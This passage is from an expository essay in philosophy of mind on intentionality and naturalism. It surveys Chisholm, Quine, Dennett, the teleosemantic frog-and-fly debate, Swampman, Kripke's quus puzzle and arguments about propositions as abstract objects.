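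Dispositions are a more interesting test. C. B. Martin and K. Pfeifer argued in 1986 that the usual marks of intentionality also apply to purely physical dispositions, such as solubility. Place (1996), in *Intentionality as the Mark of the Dispositional*, checked this by comparing two sentences, "Joe wants to eat an apple" and "The pane of glass is liable to break". Joe's desire is directed at an event that has not happened and may never happen, and so, in a sense, is the brittleness of the glass. Joe need not want an apple of any particular size, and the pane is not liable to break into any particular number of pieces.

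The two sentences differ on the third mark. Even if the red apple on the left is the one that Jane picked, Joe may want to eat the red apple on the left without wanting to eat the apple that Jane picked. Place tried repeatedly to construct a parallel case for the glass, until the philosopher Mark Sainsbury convinced him that none of his attempts had worked. Place concluded that being directed at something that may never exist is the mark of dispositions in general, and that the third mark concerns only how we report what people say or would say.

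If Place is right, the feature that puzzled Brentano is present in any window, and naturalists need not find it mysterious. But Chisholm has an answer. He had already considered a weapon that is "capable of causing the destruction of Boston", which we can redescribe by saying that Boston would be destroyed if someone placed the weapon suitably. Similarly, we can say that the window would break if something hit it. But we cannot say that Joe would eat an apple if one were in front of him, because he might take it for a wax model, or be saving it for Jane. To get the conditional right, we have to mention his other beliefs and desires, just as with Jones and his aunt. This difference between Joe and the window supports Chisholm's thesis better than any of the three marks does.

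### Whether pains and moods are about anything

Brentano held that every mental phenomenon has an object, but two of his students, Carl Stumpf and Edmund Husserl, denied that sensations do. A headache does not seem to be about anything in the way a belief about Eisenhower is. Richard Rorty wrote that pains and beliefs don't seem to have anything in common "except our refusal to call them 'physical'". He concluded that "mental" does not stand for any single property.

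Michael Tye defends Brentano's side. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a pain represents a part of the body, and that what it is like to be in pain consists in what the pain represents. This is somewhat plausible because pains seem to have locations. It also explains how someone can feel pain in an amputated foot. The pain represents a foot that does not exist, much as Diogenes searched for a man who may not have existed. Ned Block and others reply that how an experience feels is something more than what it represents.

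Moods are harder for Brentano, because people can be depressed without being depressed about anything in particular. One could say that a depressed person's mood is about everything, since everything looks bleak to them. But the bleakness could instead be an effect of the mood on their other thoughts and perceptions, in which case the mood itself would need no object.

The dispute matters to naturalists because it affects whether they need separate explanations of experience and representation. If Tye is right, a natural account of representation would also explain much of experience, as Jackson came to think about the look of red. If Block is right, explaining how thoughts can be about things would leave Levine's question about pain unanswered. On either view the problem of intentionality remains, since beliefs and desires raise it even without sensations.

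### Whether thoughts or words come first

Written words are also about things, though nobody thinks ink marks are mental. Chisholm (1984), in *The Primacy of the Intentional*, explains this by saying that words get their meaning from thoughts. On his view, the German word "Pferd" refers to horses because people use it to express thoughts about horses. He notes that most philosophers of language at the time preferred the opposite view, that people can think about horses only by using words, perhaps silently, that already refer to them.

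Wilfrid Sellars had defended a version of that opposite order in an exchange of letters with Chisholm published in 1958. Tsuchiya notes in *Meaning and Intentionality* that both men rejected the idea that one can translate talk of thinking and believing into descriptions of behaviour. They disagreed about whether an account of what words mean has to mention thoughts. Sellars held that someone who says "'Hund' means dog" is telling English speakers that "Hund" does the same job in German as "dog" does in English, not reporting a relation between a word and dogs or between a word and a thought. He imagined people who could speak meaningfully before they had any notion of inner thoughts. These people later came to explain one another's behaviour by supposing that something like silent speech went on inside them, much as physicists explain what gases do by supposing that gases contain molecules.

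Chisholm answered that thoughts would be about things even if there were no languages, whereas words would mean nothing if there were no thoughts. This mostly restates his position, but two of his earlier examples raise problems for Sellars. The horse that wants to be fed has no language, so Sellars has to treat its desire as something less than a full thought. And when Karl says "Hund" to a fox, he uses the word in a way that German speakers sometimes do but shouldn't. A word's role must therefore depend on rules, as Sellars accepted. A naturalist who follows him must explain what makes something a rule and not just a habit, without saying that people believe in the rule or intend to follow it.

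Chisholm's own method in 1984 was to take a few intentional notions as undefined and see how much he could explain with them. The main one is attributing a property to oneself. If you believe that the person who lives across the street is married, you attribute to yourself the property of living across the street from just one person, who is married. This lets him describe an odd mistake. Several doctors are wired to instruments, and one of them points to an unlabelled chart, not knowing it is his own, and says "That person has the disorder". The doctor believes of a man who is in fact himself that the man is ill, but he would not say "I am ill", because he has not directly attributed the illness to himself.

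This account is economical, but it explains reference through attribution and leaves attribution unexplained. It also requires believers to grasp properties, which Chisholm counts as abstract objects, so a strict naturalist would have to account for both attribution and abstract objects. A liberal naturalist or a theist could accept all of it.

### Quine and Dennett

W. V. Quine agreed with Chisholm that one cannot explain intentional terms using only non-intentional ones, but he drew the opposite conclusion. In a passage from *Word and Object* (1960) that Fréchette quotes, Quine wrote that one can take this result to show either that intentional language is indispensable or that it is baseless, and that he took it to show the latter.

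His reason was that translation is indeterminate. Two translators might study everything German speakers are disposed to say and produce two manuals that both fit it perfectly. In one manual, "Hund" is translated as "dog". In the other, to adapt Quine's example about rabbits, it is translated as "undetached part of a dog", and other words are translated differently to compensate. Quine thought nothing would make one manual right and the other wrong. If so, there is no fact about exactly what Karl believes when he says "Hund", and Chisholm failed to find a physical basis for such facts because they do not exist.

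This saves physicalism, but it means giving up a lot. Philosophers such as Paul Churchland have been willing to deny that there are beliefs and desires. But Diogenes's tub existed only because somebody wanted to make one, and it is hard to explain tubs without mentioning what people want. Quine's argument also considers only what speakers are disposed to say, which leaves out other physical facts. How Karl learned the word, or how his brain stores it, might favour one manual over the other, although Quine doubted it.

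Donald Davidson found a less drastic way to combine Quine's point with physicalism. He agreed that nobody can reduce mental vocabulary to physical vocabulary, but held that each mental event is a physical event, which we can describe in either. On his view, Chisholm discovered a difference between two ways of talking rather than two kinds of thing.

Daniel Dennett asks what intentional language is for. If you play chess against a computer, you could in principle predict its next move from its circuits, but it is much easier to suppose that it wants to win, knows the rules and will choose a good move. Dennett calls this taking the "intentional stance". The case resembles Chisholm's cash register, but the chess program is far too complicated for anyone to replace talk of wanting and knowing with a remark about keys and slips. Dennett thinks that people likewise depend on this stance to predict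 one another, and that having beliefs amounts to being something whose behaviour one can reliably predict in this way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this view "instrumentalist" and reports a common worry that beliefs could hardly be so useful for prediction if they were not real. Dennett has answered that beliefs are as real as centres of gravity. Engineers need a crane's centre of gravity to predict whether the crane will topple. Nobody would find a centre of gravity by taking the crane apart, but the predictions succeed because they pick up a real pattern in how its weight is distributed.

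Chisholm would ask who is taking the intentional stance, because treating a computer as wanting to win means supposing something about it, and supposing is an intentional state. If that state is also just a matter of how someone else could predict the supposer's behaviour, the explanation seems never to reach a thought that is about something in its own right. For this reason, John Searle holds that human thoughts have original intentionality, while the intentionality of chess programs and sentences derives from ours. Dennett rejects the distinction. He argues that natural selection, an unthinking process, designed human minds, so they have no more original intentionality than the machines people design.

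## The frog and the fly: natural accounts of what a thought is about

Dennett traces the intentionality of human minds to natural selection. Other naturalists have tried to say exactly how selection, or some other natural process, could make a brain state be about something. Their favourite example is a frog. When something small and dark moves past, the frog's visual system signals its tongue muscles, and the frog snaps at it. Usually it gets a fly, but it will also snap at a lead pellet.

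The pellet really is small, dark and moving, so the frog is mistaken only if its visual state represented something more, such as a fly or food. A frog has no language, and nobody taught it what its brain states mean. If some physical fact about frogs determines what the state represents, naturalists will have begun to explain how Karl could think "dog" in front of a fox.

### Information cannot be false

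The American philosopher Fred Dretske started from things that have no minds. Tracks in the snow carry information about animals whether or not anyone reads them. As Dretske (1983) defines it in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a signal carries the information that something is so if two conditions hold:

1. Given the signal, and whatever the receiver already knows, the probability that it is so is 1.
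2. Given only what the receiver already knows, the probability is less than 1.

Suppose a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones, and someone draws a ball without showing it to you. The ball is probably red, but you don't know that it is, and Dretske concludes that you lack the information that it is red. The frog is in a similar position if 94 of every 100 things that set off its signal are flies and the other 6 are pellets. The signal then carries the information that there is a fly or a pellet, but not the information that there is a fly.

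Another reason Dretske required certainty was that information should survive being passed along a chain of signals. If a first signal makes a second 91 percent probable, and the second makes a fly 91 percent probable, the first may make a fly only about 83 percent probable. With any threshold below 100 percent, information could therefore be lost along a chain even if every link met the threshold. The philosopher Patrick Suppes thought this requirement was a mistake, but in *Probability and information* he did not regard it as fatal to Dretske's general plan.

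Information of this kind already has one of Chisholm's marks. A compass carries information about where the North Pole is but not about where polar bears live, even if they all live near the Pole, because no law of nature keeps them there. So a true report about a compass can become false when one description of a place is replaced with another that fits the same place, even though a compass has no mind.

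But information cannot be false. If a signal carries the information that there is a fly, there is a fly. A theory on which a state means whatever causes it also cannot account for error. If pellets as well as flies cause the frog's state, then on this theory the state means "fly or pellet", and snapping at a pellet is no mistake. The same is true of anything else that fools the frog. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the theory gives a state the content "this *or* that" when we expect it to mean one thing and sometimes be wrong. Artiga and Sebastián argue in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that newer informational theories have not fully solved it.

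Dretske's first solution appealed to learning. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, and corrects the child's answers, until some structure in the child's brain responds to the information that a thing is a bird. If the child later calls an aeroplane a bird, the structure is failing to do what it developed to do, so the child has a false belief. Fodor objected that if an aeroplane had flown past on the last day of training, the child would probably have called that a bird too, so we could just as well say that the child learned to recognise birds *or* aeroplanes. Replying that the teacher meant to teach "bird" doesn't solve the problem, because it explains what the child's thought is about by what the teacher's thought is about.

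### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution was that some causes of a thought depend on others. Foxes can make people think "dog" only because dogs do. If dogs no longer caused the thought, foxes would not cause it either. But if people became better at recognising foxes, dogs would go on causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* states the theory in three conditions, which for this thought are:

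1. It is a law that dogs cause it.
2. Anything else that causes it does so only because dogs do, and not the other way round.
3. This dependence holds now, and is not just a matter of how the thought came about.

The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food once did, but salivating is not a thought about food.

Several objections concern causes that seem not to depend on the right thing. A surgeon with an electrode could presumably trigger the brain state for "dog" even if dogs never did. Dogs cause the thought only by way of patterns of light on the retina, so the dependence can run in the wrong direction. The theory also has trouble with things that people cannot tell apart. Jade can be either of two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Before anyone could distinguish them, neither could have stopped causing thoughts of jade unless the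 other did too, so the dependence was mutual.

The frog is a problem for the theory, at least for anyone who thinks it mistakes pellets for flies. If flies turned pale and no longer caused the frog's signal, pellets still would. So pellets' power to cause the signal does not depend on flies' power to cause it, and the theory cannot imply that the signal means "fly".

For human beings, the main question is why the dependence holds. The natural answer, that foxes make us think "dog" because we mistake them for dogs, assumes that the thought already means "dog", which is what the theory was meant to explain. Unless Fodor can describe a physical mechanism that produces the dependence without relying on meaning, he has only described a pattern in thoughts that are already about something.

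### What the state is for

Most naturalists who work on the problem have turned to biology, because organs can malfunction. A damaged pineal gland may be unable to secrete melatonin, but secreting melatonin is still its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) sets out the usual account, on which an organ's function is whatever earlier organs of its type did that helped the animal's ancestors survive and reproduce, and so caused natural selection to favour that type. If the frog's visual state has the function of corresponding to something, it can fail to do so, and that would be an error. The function must not come from anybody's plans, since plans are already about something.

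Dretske adopted functions in 1986 but found a difficulty with them. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them down along the earth's magnetic field, away from the oxygen near the surface. A bar magnet held above them can draw them up into the oxygen, which kills them. If the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free water, they have misrepresented where it is, but if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have worked perfectly. Natural selection favoured the bacteria because their magnets indicated oxygen-free water by indicating the direction of the field, so it is not obvious which function to choose.

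### Food, or something small and dark

Ruth Millikan looks at the part of the animal that uses the state. On her theory, a representation passes from a producer to a consumer, and the two have evolved or learned to work together. She takes the content to be whatever had to be true when earlier consumers did what selection preserved them for doing. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so the slap means danger, even if most slaps are false alarms. Millikan's theory therefore doesn't require the probability of danger, given a slap, to be 1.

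The consumer of the frog's visual state is the mechanism that shoots out its tongue. That mechanism's function is to feed the frog, which it can do only when food is within reach. So the visual state means roughly "frog food here", and it is false when a pellet triggers it.

A fly that carries a disease might kill a frog instead of feeding it, so critics ask why the frog's state doesn't mean "uninfected food, with no crow standing by". Millikan answers that nothing reaching the frog's eyes carries information about infection. This reply looks unstable. If the sight of a small moving thing carries information about food because such things are usually edible, it seems to carry information about infection too, because such things are usually uninfected.

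Paul Pietroski objects that Millikan's theory attributes to animals thoughts they do not seem to have. He imagines colour-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause and that they enjoy. These kimu climb a hill each morning to see the red sunrise, and so avoid predators called snorf that hunt in the valley at dawn. Selection favours the mutation only because it helps them avoid snorf, so on Millikan's theory the state means that there are no snorf about. Yet these kimu would run towards a red flag planted among a crowd of snorf. Millikan accepts this consequence of her theory. *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication*, forthcoming in *Análisis Filosófico*, builds on her theory to explain animal signals but concludes from objections like Pietroski's that the theory is not adequate on its own.

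Karen Neander starts instead with the system that produces the representation. A frog's visual system cannot detect whether a thing is nutritious, so selection cannot have favoured it for responding to nutrition. Selection favoured it for responding to things that are small, dark and moving, so that is what its state represents. The system also responds to patterns of light, but Neander excludes these because responding to the light was only a means of responding to the thing. For similar reasons, she would say the kimu see red.

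On Neander's theory, a frog that snaps at a pellet correctly sees a small dark moving thing, and is just unlucky that it isn't food. Frogs can still misperceive, though. After damage to the thalamus, a brain region, they will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs, which are not small dark moving things of the right kind.

### Toads and moving strips

Neander relies on experiments that the German neuroscientist Jörg-Peter Ewert and his colleagues began with common toads in the early 1960s. Ewert describes them in *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*. The researchers moved black shapes around a toad at a constant speed against a white background, and counted how often it turned towards them in a period such as a minute. They varied each shape's length along its direction of movement, its length across that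 direction, or both.

Toads turned towards a strip more often when it was lengthened, within limits, in its direction of movement, and less often when it was extended across that direction. So a toad treats a strip as prey when it moves lengthwise, like a worm, and ignores the same strip when it moves at right angles to its length. It makes no difference whether the strip travels horizontally or vertically, provided it moves lengthwise. Young toads show this preference as soon as they have changed from tadpoles, which are vegetarian, and before they have caught any prey.

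The researchers then looked for the cells responsible. Retinal cells did not respond in a way that matched the toads' preferences, but T5.2 cells did. These cells are in the optic tectum, a part of the midbrain that receives signals from the eyes. In freely moving toads, a T5.2 cell fired increasingly fast as a wormlike strip approached, and the toad turned towards the strip shortly after the firing peaked. The upright strip produced one or two impulses, and the toad stayed still. When the researchers destroyed a nearby region that normally inhibits the tectum, T5.2 cells fired in strong bursts, and the toads stopped distinguishing the two kinds of strip. Electrically stimulating the layer that contains these cells made toads try to catch prey that was not there.

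None of the strips was edible. If Millikan is right, the toads that turned towards them misrepresented them every time, whereas if Neander is right, they mostly saw them correctly. The recordings cannot show which description is correct, because the two philosophers agree about what the cells respond to. But the experiments do support Neander about what sort of content helps explain vision. The lengthwise and upright strips were equally worthless as food, so only their shape and movement can explain why the toad treated them differently. Millikan can accept this and still hold that the state means food, even though shape causes it.

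The choice also depends on what kind of function a visual state has. Collier's *Seeing Past Causes* compares Neander's view, that a state's function is to be caused by something, with the view that its function is to vary with something. Being prey may not cause a T5.2 cell to fire, but in a toad's natural surroundings the firing varies with both prey and wormlike shapes, so on the second view it could represent both.

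### Whether selection can settle the matter

Fodor thought no appeal to selection could explain what a thought is about. Suppose every small dark moving thing in a frog's pond is a fly. Then frogs that snap at flies and frogs that snap at small dark moving things eat the same meals and leave the same number of offspring. Even so, Fodor observes in *Against Darwinism*, a mechanism selected for catching flies is not necessarily one selected for catching "ambient black nuisances". "Selected for" therefore has Chisholm's third mark, and Fodor suspected that anyone who relied on it was already using mental vocabulary.

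That suspicion seems excessive. A purely physical relation can have the third mark, as the compass example showed, and explanations in general have it too. If the man in the blue hat fell because the ice was slippery, it does not follow that he fell because the ice was blue, even if it was. Likewise, frogs' ancestors survived because flies are nutritious, and they would have starved on pellets, even if their pond never contained any.

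A harder problem is that one trait usually does several useful things in a row. In Neander's example, a new form of haemoglobin increased the uptake of oxygen in a population of antelope. This let them graze on higher ground, which improved their diet and so their health. Selection favoured the haemoglobin for all of these effects. Likewise, it favoured the frog's detector for responding to small dark things, thereby helping the frog catch them, and thereby feeding it. Millikan and Neander each use just one of these effects to settle what the frog's state means. Nicholas Agar includes several, so that the state means "small, dark, moving frog food", while Manolo Martínez prefers something like "fly", the natural kind that explains why those properties occur together.

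This much disagreement may suggest that there is no single right answer. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga reports a consensus that no proposal so far is convincing, then offers his own. Frances Egan, commenting on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, similarly doubted that any informational or biological theory picks out contents as fine-grained as those we assume mental representations have. Dennett and others reply that the content of frogs' states may simply be a little vague. That seems acceptable for frogs, but a naturalist who gives this reply must explain why human thoughts are more definite (for example, why Karl is thinking about dogs rather than about dogs or dog-shaped things).

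The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Tyler Burge objects to the whole approach because he thinks fulfilling a biological function is a practical success, which is different from being accurate. A beaver's false alarm, for example, is inaccurate but may do no harm. Millikan can reply that she does not identify truth with success. For her, the content is the condition that explained past successes, so a particular belief can be true but useless, or succeed by luck even though it is false.

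### Swampman

The best-known objection to these theories is based on a thought experiment that Donald Davidson described in 1987. Particles in a swamp come together by chance to form a perfect physical duplicate of Davidson. The duplicate, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house and talks about philosophy, and nobody notices the difference. But he has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so no part of him has been selected for anything. If content depends on a history of selection, he has no beliefs or desires, and does not see the front door as a door.

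Most people find it hard to accept that Swampman has no beliefs. Millikan and Neander reply that this intuition is a poor guide. If beliefs are states with a certain history, then a Swampman with beliefs is as impossible as water without H2O, however easy he is to imagine. Other things in biology also depend on history. For example, a creature that merely resembled your daughter, atom for atom, would not be your offspring.

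Papineau instead takes his theory to be about what beliefs are in the actual world, so it doesn't matter whether a merely possible Swampman would have any. Peter Schulte objects that this gives up on reducing beliefs to anything. If Swampman could have beliefs with no history of selection, it is hard to see how being a belief could *consist* in having such a history.

Other philosophers define a trait's function without appealing to its history. Bence Nanay holds, roughly, that a trait has a function if performing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman's eyes have a function just as Davidson's do. Critics doubt that this is a satisfactory account of functions.

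The objection is strongest when it concerns experience. Many philosophers think that anyone physically identical to Davidson would have the same experiences, so a tomato would look red to Swampman. It would then seem to him that something red was there, which sounds like a state with content. Dretske accepted that Swampman might have no experiences. Neander and Papineau hold that he could have experiences that represent nothing. The comparison with water helps less here, because it is hard to believe that a red experience could be just like Davidson's and yet not present anything as red.

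### Thoughts about quarks and tomorrow

Even a correct theory of what a frog's perceptions are about would leave most human thought unexplained, including thoughts about democracy, quarks and next Tuesday. Quarks are everywhere, so no ancestor benefited from telling places that had them from places that did not. Next Tuesday is in the future, so it has not yet affected anyone. Neander accepts this limit. Mendelovici and Bourget explain in *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, their review of her 2017 book, that she set out to solve only the part of Brentano's problem she thought within reach, the content of simple perceptual states.

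Millikan tries to go further by arguing that new things can inherit functions from the older mechanisms that produce them. An octopus may produce a skin pattern that no octopus has had before. The pattern still has the function of hiding the octopus against the seabed beneath it, because the mechanism that made it has the function of producing camouflage. Similarly, evolution might have given us mechanisms for learning to recognise faces, and one of these could acquire the function of recognising your neighbour.

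Papineau begins with desires. Selection or learning favoured a desire because it produced a certain effect, and the desire is for that effect. A belief is true if the actions based on it would satisfy the desires it works with. If you want food and walk to the fridge, the belief behind your action is that there is food in the fridge. This resembles Braithwaite's definition of belief, which Chisholm refuted with the example of the people who went over Niagara Falls. Papineau can answer this case because he applies the condition to whole sets of beliefs, and the victims were right about the depth of the water but presumably wrong about their chances. He still has to explain desires that never helped anyone to survive, such as a wish to die or to change the past. His best reply is that we build new desires from concepts that got their content in simpler desires, though he has not worked this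 out in detail.

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) offers a broader account of simple representations. He thinks they occur where a system meets three conditions. First, it reliably produces some outcome from varied inputs and in varied circumstances. Second, evolution, learning or the system's own survival has stabilised its tendency to do so. Third, it produces the outcome using inner parts that carry information about the world or whose arrangement mirrors it, as a map's does. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not qualify, but one that also responds to light might.

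Shea reduces the problem of Swampman by including an individual's own survival in his conditions for representation. Swampman would begin to represent things once his behaviour had helped to keep him alive. But many plants and bacteria still seem to meet Shea's conditions, which Burge regards as absurd because biologists can explain what bacteria do without mentioning representations. Shea also deliberately leaves aside the beliefs and desires of whole persons. The most careful recent theories therefore explain the least controversial cases, but not yet the thoughts that troubled Chisholm.

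### What makes "plus" mean addition

Arithmetic provides a sharper test, because addition has an answer for infinitely many pairs of numbers that nobody has considered. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke asks you to suppose that you have never added a number as large as 57. You now work out 68 + 57 and answer 125. A sceptic says that, given what you have always meant by "plus", you should have answered 5. Perhaps you meant "quus", which works as follows:

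- If both numbers are smaller than 57, *x* quus *y* is *x* + *y*.
- Otherwise, *x* quus *y* is 5.

All your past answers fit quus as well as they fit addition. If you reply that you learned a general method, such as counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result, the sceptic will ask what you meant by "count". Kripke accepts that 68 + 57 is 125, and asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant addition.

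An obvious candidate is your disposition. If someone had asked you yesterday, you would have said 125. Kripke has three objections to this. First, your dispositions are finite, since some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them. Second, you are disposed to make mistakes. If you regularly forget to carry a digit, your dispositions fit some function other than addition, and the theory implies that you mean that function and are not making mistakes, which is the disjunction problem again. Third, if we count only the answers you would give under ideal conditions, it is difficult to define those conditions except as the ones in which you give the answer that fits what you mean.

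His third objection is that meaning is normative. If you meant addition, you *should* say 125, but a disposition concerns only what you *will* say.

Defenders of biological functions have a reply to the first two objections. Millikan's example is the male hoverfly, which intercepts passing females by turning through an angle that depends on how fast they cross its field of view. There are no doubt some angles that no ancestor ever needed, so a rule with an exception at one of them would fit everything hoverflies have ever done. But the exception doesn't help explain how they found mates, so it isn't part of the rule that selection favoured. An exception for numbers above 56 likewise doesn't help explain why addition has been so useful to people. This is a good reply to quus, provided that the simpler rule is what explains the success. Fodor would doubt that there is any fact about this, for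 the same reasons as with the frog.

Naturalists can answer the third objection by distinguishing what is correct from what someone ought to do. If you mean addition, 125 is the correct answer, but whether you ought to give it depends on other things, such as whether you want to tell the truth. Millikan, Neander and their allies say that functions provide only standards of correctness, just as a doctor can say that a heart is failing without blaming the heart. If meaning is normative only in this sense, its normativity poses no special problem for naturalism. Kripke thought meaning also involved what someone ought to do, but his argument relies heavily on the word "should", which can be used in either sense.

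Kripke himself proposes, in a view he attributes to Ludwig Wittgenstein, that no fact about an individual makes it true that they mean addition. We say that people mean addition when their answers agree with ours often enough for us to trust them with sums. This resembles Price's strategy of explaining how we use words instead of looking for what they stand for. But it is hard to apply to thought in general, because when other people are willing to say that you are adding, they seem to be having a further thought that is about something.

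### Whether content comes from experience

Kripke also asked whether meaning addition by "plus" might be a special experience. He dismissed the idea because, even if a particular feeling, like a headache, came over you whenever you thought "plus", it would not help you work out what to answer for 68 + 57.

A growing group of philosophers thinks that he gave up on experience too soon. Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued in 2002 that some content comes from phenomenal character alone. In their example, a brain in a vat has experiences exactly like yours. It has never met a dog or a tomato, but it still has the experience of a red, round thing in front of it, and that experience is accurate only if the world is a certain way. They think the same is true of thoughts. What it is like to think that rabbits have tails differs from what it is like to think that collections of undetached rabbit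 parts have tail-subsets. If so, Quine was wrong that nothing could decide between the two translations, and Swampman can think about rabbits as soon as he is conscious.

Angela Mendelovici adds an argument from error. As Jackson came to believe, colour experience may present tomatoes as having a simple quality that nothing has. If so, no tomato caused an experience by having that quality, and none of our ancestors benefited from detecting it. A theory based on causes or functions therefore seems unable to explain how experience could represent it. Her opponents can deny that experience represents any such quality.

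People believe many things while they are asleep or thinking about something else, and these beliefs seem to have no phenomenal character. Kriegel responds in *The Sources of Intentionality* (2011) that only conscious experiences have content in their own right. An unconscious belief has content because a suitable interpreter would ascribe that content to it. This is close to Dennett's view, except that the interpreter's experiences need no further interpreter to give them content, which stops the regress. Mendelovici holds that what passes through our minds when we think about democracy is quite thin, and that we give it a richer content by taking it to stand for more.

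Kripke's objection is still the view's weak point. It is plausible that an experience of red presents redness, but much less clear how any experience could determine the right answer for every pair of numbers. Reference is also a problem, because someone in a world with XYZ in its lakes could have experiences exactly like ours and yet think about XYZ where we think about water. Most defenders of the view accept that causes help to settle such cases, which would mean that experience alone does not determine what every thought is about.

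If they are right about the rest, a strict naturalist cannot follow Tye in explaining content first and then using it to explain experience. The explanatory gap about pain would extend to thought, and a zombie would have no beliefs. A liberal naturalist who treats experience as basic would be better placed to account for content, because it would come with experience. But if experiences also have no physical effects, then what people are thinking about makes no difference to what they do. Diogenes' wish to find an honest man, for example, would not be why he carried his lamp through Athens.

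## A belief two people share: propositions as abstract objects

Anna speaks only English and Boris speaks only Russian, but both believe that snow is white. So there is something they both believe. Platonists hold that this thing is a proposition and that propositions are abstract objects, which have no location in space or time and no effects. If Platonists are right, strict naturalism is false, because even ordinary remarks about what people believe commit us to abstract objects.

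Theories such as Millikan's are meant to explain what makes a thought be about snow. A platonist can accept one of these theories and still hold that it leaves out the proposition Anna and Boris both believe.

### The argument from belief reports

The American philosopher Mark Balaguer, who does not accept platonism himself, sets out the usual argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Platonism in Metaphysics*. Adapted to Anna, it runs:

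1. "Anna believes that snow is white" is true.
2. In this sentence, "that snow is white" is a singular term, which means that it works like a name and stands for one thing.
3. If a simple sentence is true, the things its singular terms stand for exist.
4. So there is something that "that snow is white" stands for.
5. It is not a sentence, a mental event or anything else physical or mental.
6. So it is an abstract object.

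The inferences we can make support the second premise. If Anna believes that snow is white, then she believes something, just as she kicks something if she kicks a ball. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* gives a longer example. If Charles believes everything Thomas said, and Thomas said that cats purr, then Charles believes that cats purr. This inference is easy to explain if "that cats purr" names a thing that one person can say and another can believe.

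The third premise is limited to simple sentences because other sentences don't commit the speaker to the existence of what they name. Someone who says "If Santa Claus lives at the North Pole, we should be able to find him" does not imply that Santa Claus exists.

False beliefs are a problem for the suggestion that what Anna believes is the fact that snow is white. A child might believe that snow is powdered sugar, and there is no such fact for the child to believe.

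A sentence seems more promising, since sentences can be false. Balaguer replies, with an argument that goes back to Alonzo Church, that Boris would presumably believe a Russian sentence and Anna an English one. Fodor held that people think in a language of the brain, but a sentence in Boris's brain is not in Anna's. They might share a *type* of sentence, as two printed copies of "Cats are cute" do. But a type is not any particular patch of ink or pattern of neurons, so platonists count it as an abstract object too.

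Davidson suggested that reports of belief relate people to the reporter's own words. On this view, Boris believes the English sentence we use to report his belief, because it means the same as some Russian sentence he accepts. Balaguer replies, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Platonism in Metaphysics*, that Boris presumably believes that 17.427 is greater than 13.961, although probably nobody has ever said or written this in Russian. The example is also a problem for the view that people believe sentences in their brains, since Boris may never have thought about those two numbers. He would certainly agree if someone asked him, but then he believes something other than a sentence that anyone has produced.

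### Shared thoughts and truths without minds

Frege had argued for the same conclusion by comparing thoughts (his word for propositions) with ideas (his word for sensations and mental images). An idea belongs to one person, and nobody else can have your headache. If thoughts were like that, you and I would each have our own Pythagorean theorem, and we could never disagree about the same one. We also can't see or touch a thought. So Frege placed thoughts in a "third realm" besides the physical world and the contents of minds. He wrote that a thinker "must take them as they are" rather than create them.

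The usual reply to Frege's argument is that things can be alike without sharing a further object. Two balls can both be red without there being a third thing, redness, that both are related to, and two people can have exactly similar headaches. Perhaps Anna's and Boris's beliefs are alike in the same way. Frege's argument therefore needs support from the first argument, because the inferences about Charles and Thomas seem to require a thing that is said and believed, not just a similarity.

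Another argument starts from the possibility of a world with rocks but no minds. In such a world, it would be true that there are rocks. Only what exists can be true, so the proposition that there are rocks would exist without any minds, and therefore cannot be a mental event. By a parallel argument, the proposition that 2 + 2 = 4 cannot be a physical object, because it would have been true even if there had been no physical objects.

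Conceptualists, who think that propositions exist only in minds, have a good answer to this. John Pollock imagined a picture of a situation in which there are no pictures. The picture shows that situation correctly, although it would not have existed in it. Likewise, a proposition can be true *at* a possible world if it correctly describes that world, without being true *in* it, which would require it to exist there. The conceptualist can therefore say that "there are rocks" is true at the mindless world but not in it. Ingthorsson makes the related point in *Truthmakers Without Truth* that even if the rocks would have been there without us, it does not follow that any truths would have been there too.

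This answer needs an account of possible worlds, and platonists object to it on that point. Many philosophers take a possible world to be a complete and consistent set of propositions, where "consistent" normally means that all of them could be true together. If so, every possible world, including the mindless one, is a situation in which there would have been true propositions. David Lewis's possible worlds avoid this difficulty because they are concrete universes as real as ours, but few people can believe in them. A conceptualist could also treat consistency as a basic notion that needs no definition.

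However, platonists may need the same distinction. Socrates might never have existed. The proposition that he does not exist is about him, and many philosophers think that such a proposition could not exist without him. If they are right, the proposition correctly describes a situation in which it would not have existed. The argument from mindless worlds is therefore weaker than the argument from belief reports.

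### Belief reports that name nothing

A naturalist can deny that "that snow is white" names anything. Arthur Prior grouped "that" with "believes", dividing "Anna believes that snow is white" into "Anna", "believes that" and "snow is white". On his view, "believes that" joins a name to a sentence, much as "and" joins two sentences without naming anything.

Some verbs support his view. If Ralph fears that the killer is coming, he does not fear a proposition, since propositions cause nothing. People can imagine that it will snow without imagining the proposition that it will snow. But these examples are not decisive. "Assert" and "claim" mean nearly the same, yet we can say that someone asserted a proposition and not, in the same sense, that they claimed one. Everyone has to explain that difference. Jeffrey King, an American philosopher who believes in propositions, suggests that some verbs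 change their meaning depending on the kind of phrase that follows.

Prior's view has more difficulty with "There is something that Anna and Boris both believe". His followers read it as "For some *p*, Anna believes that *p* and Boris believes that *p*", where *p* stands in for a sentence rather than the name of an object. This preserves the inference without positing a proposition. Balaguer doubts that there is good evidence that English works this way. Thomas Hofweber offers as evidence that we can say Fred admires some detective, namely Sherlock Holmes, without committing ourselves to Holmes's existence. "Something" may work the same way when we talk about belief.

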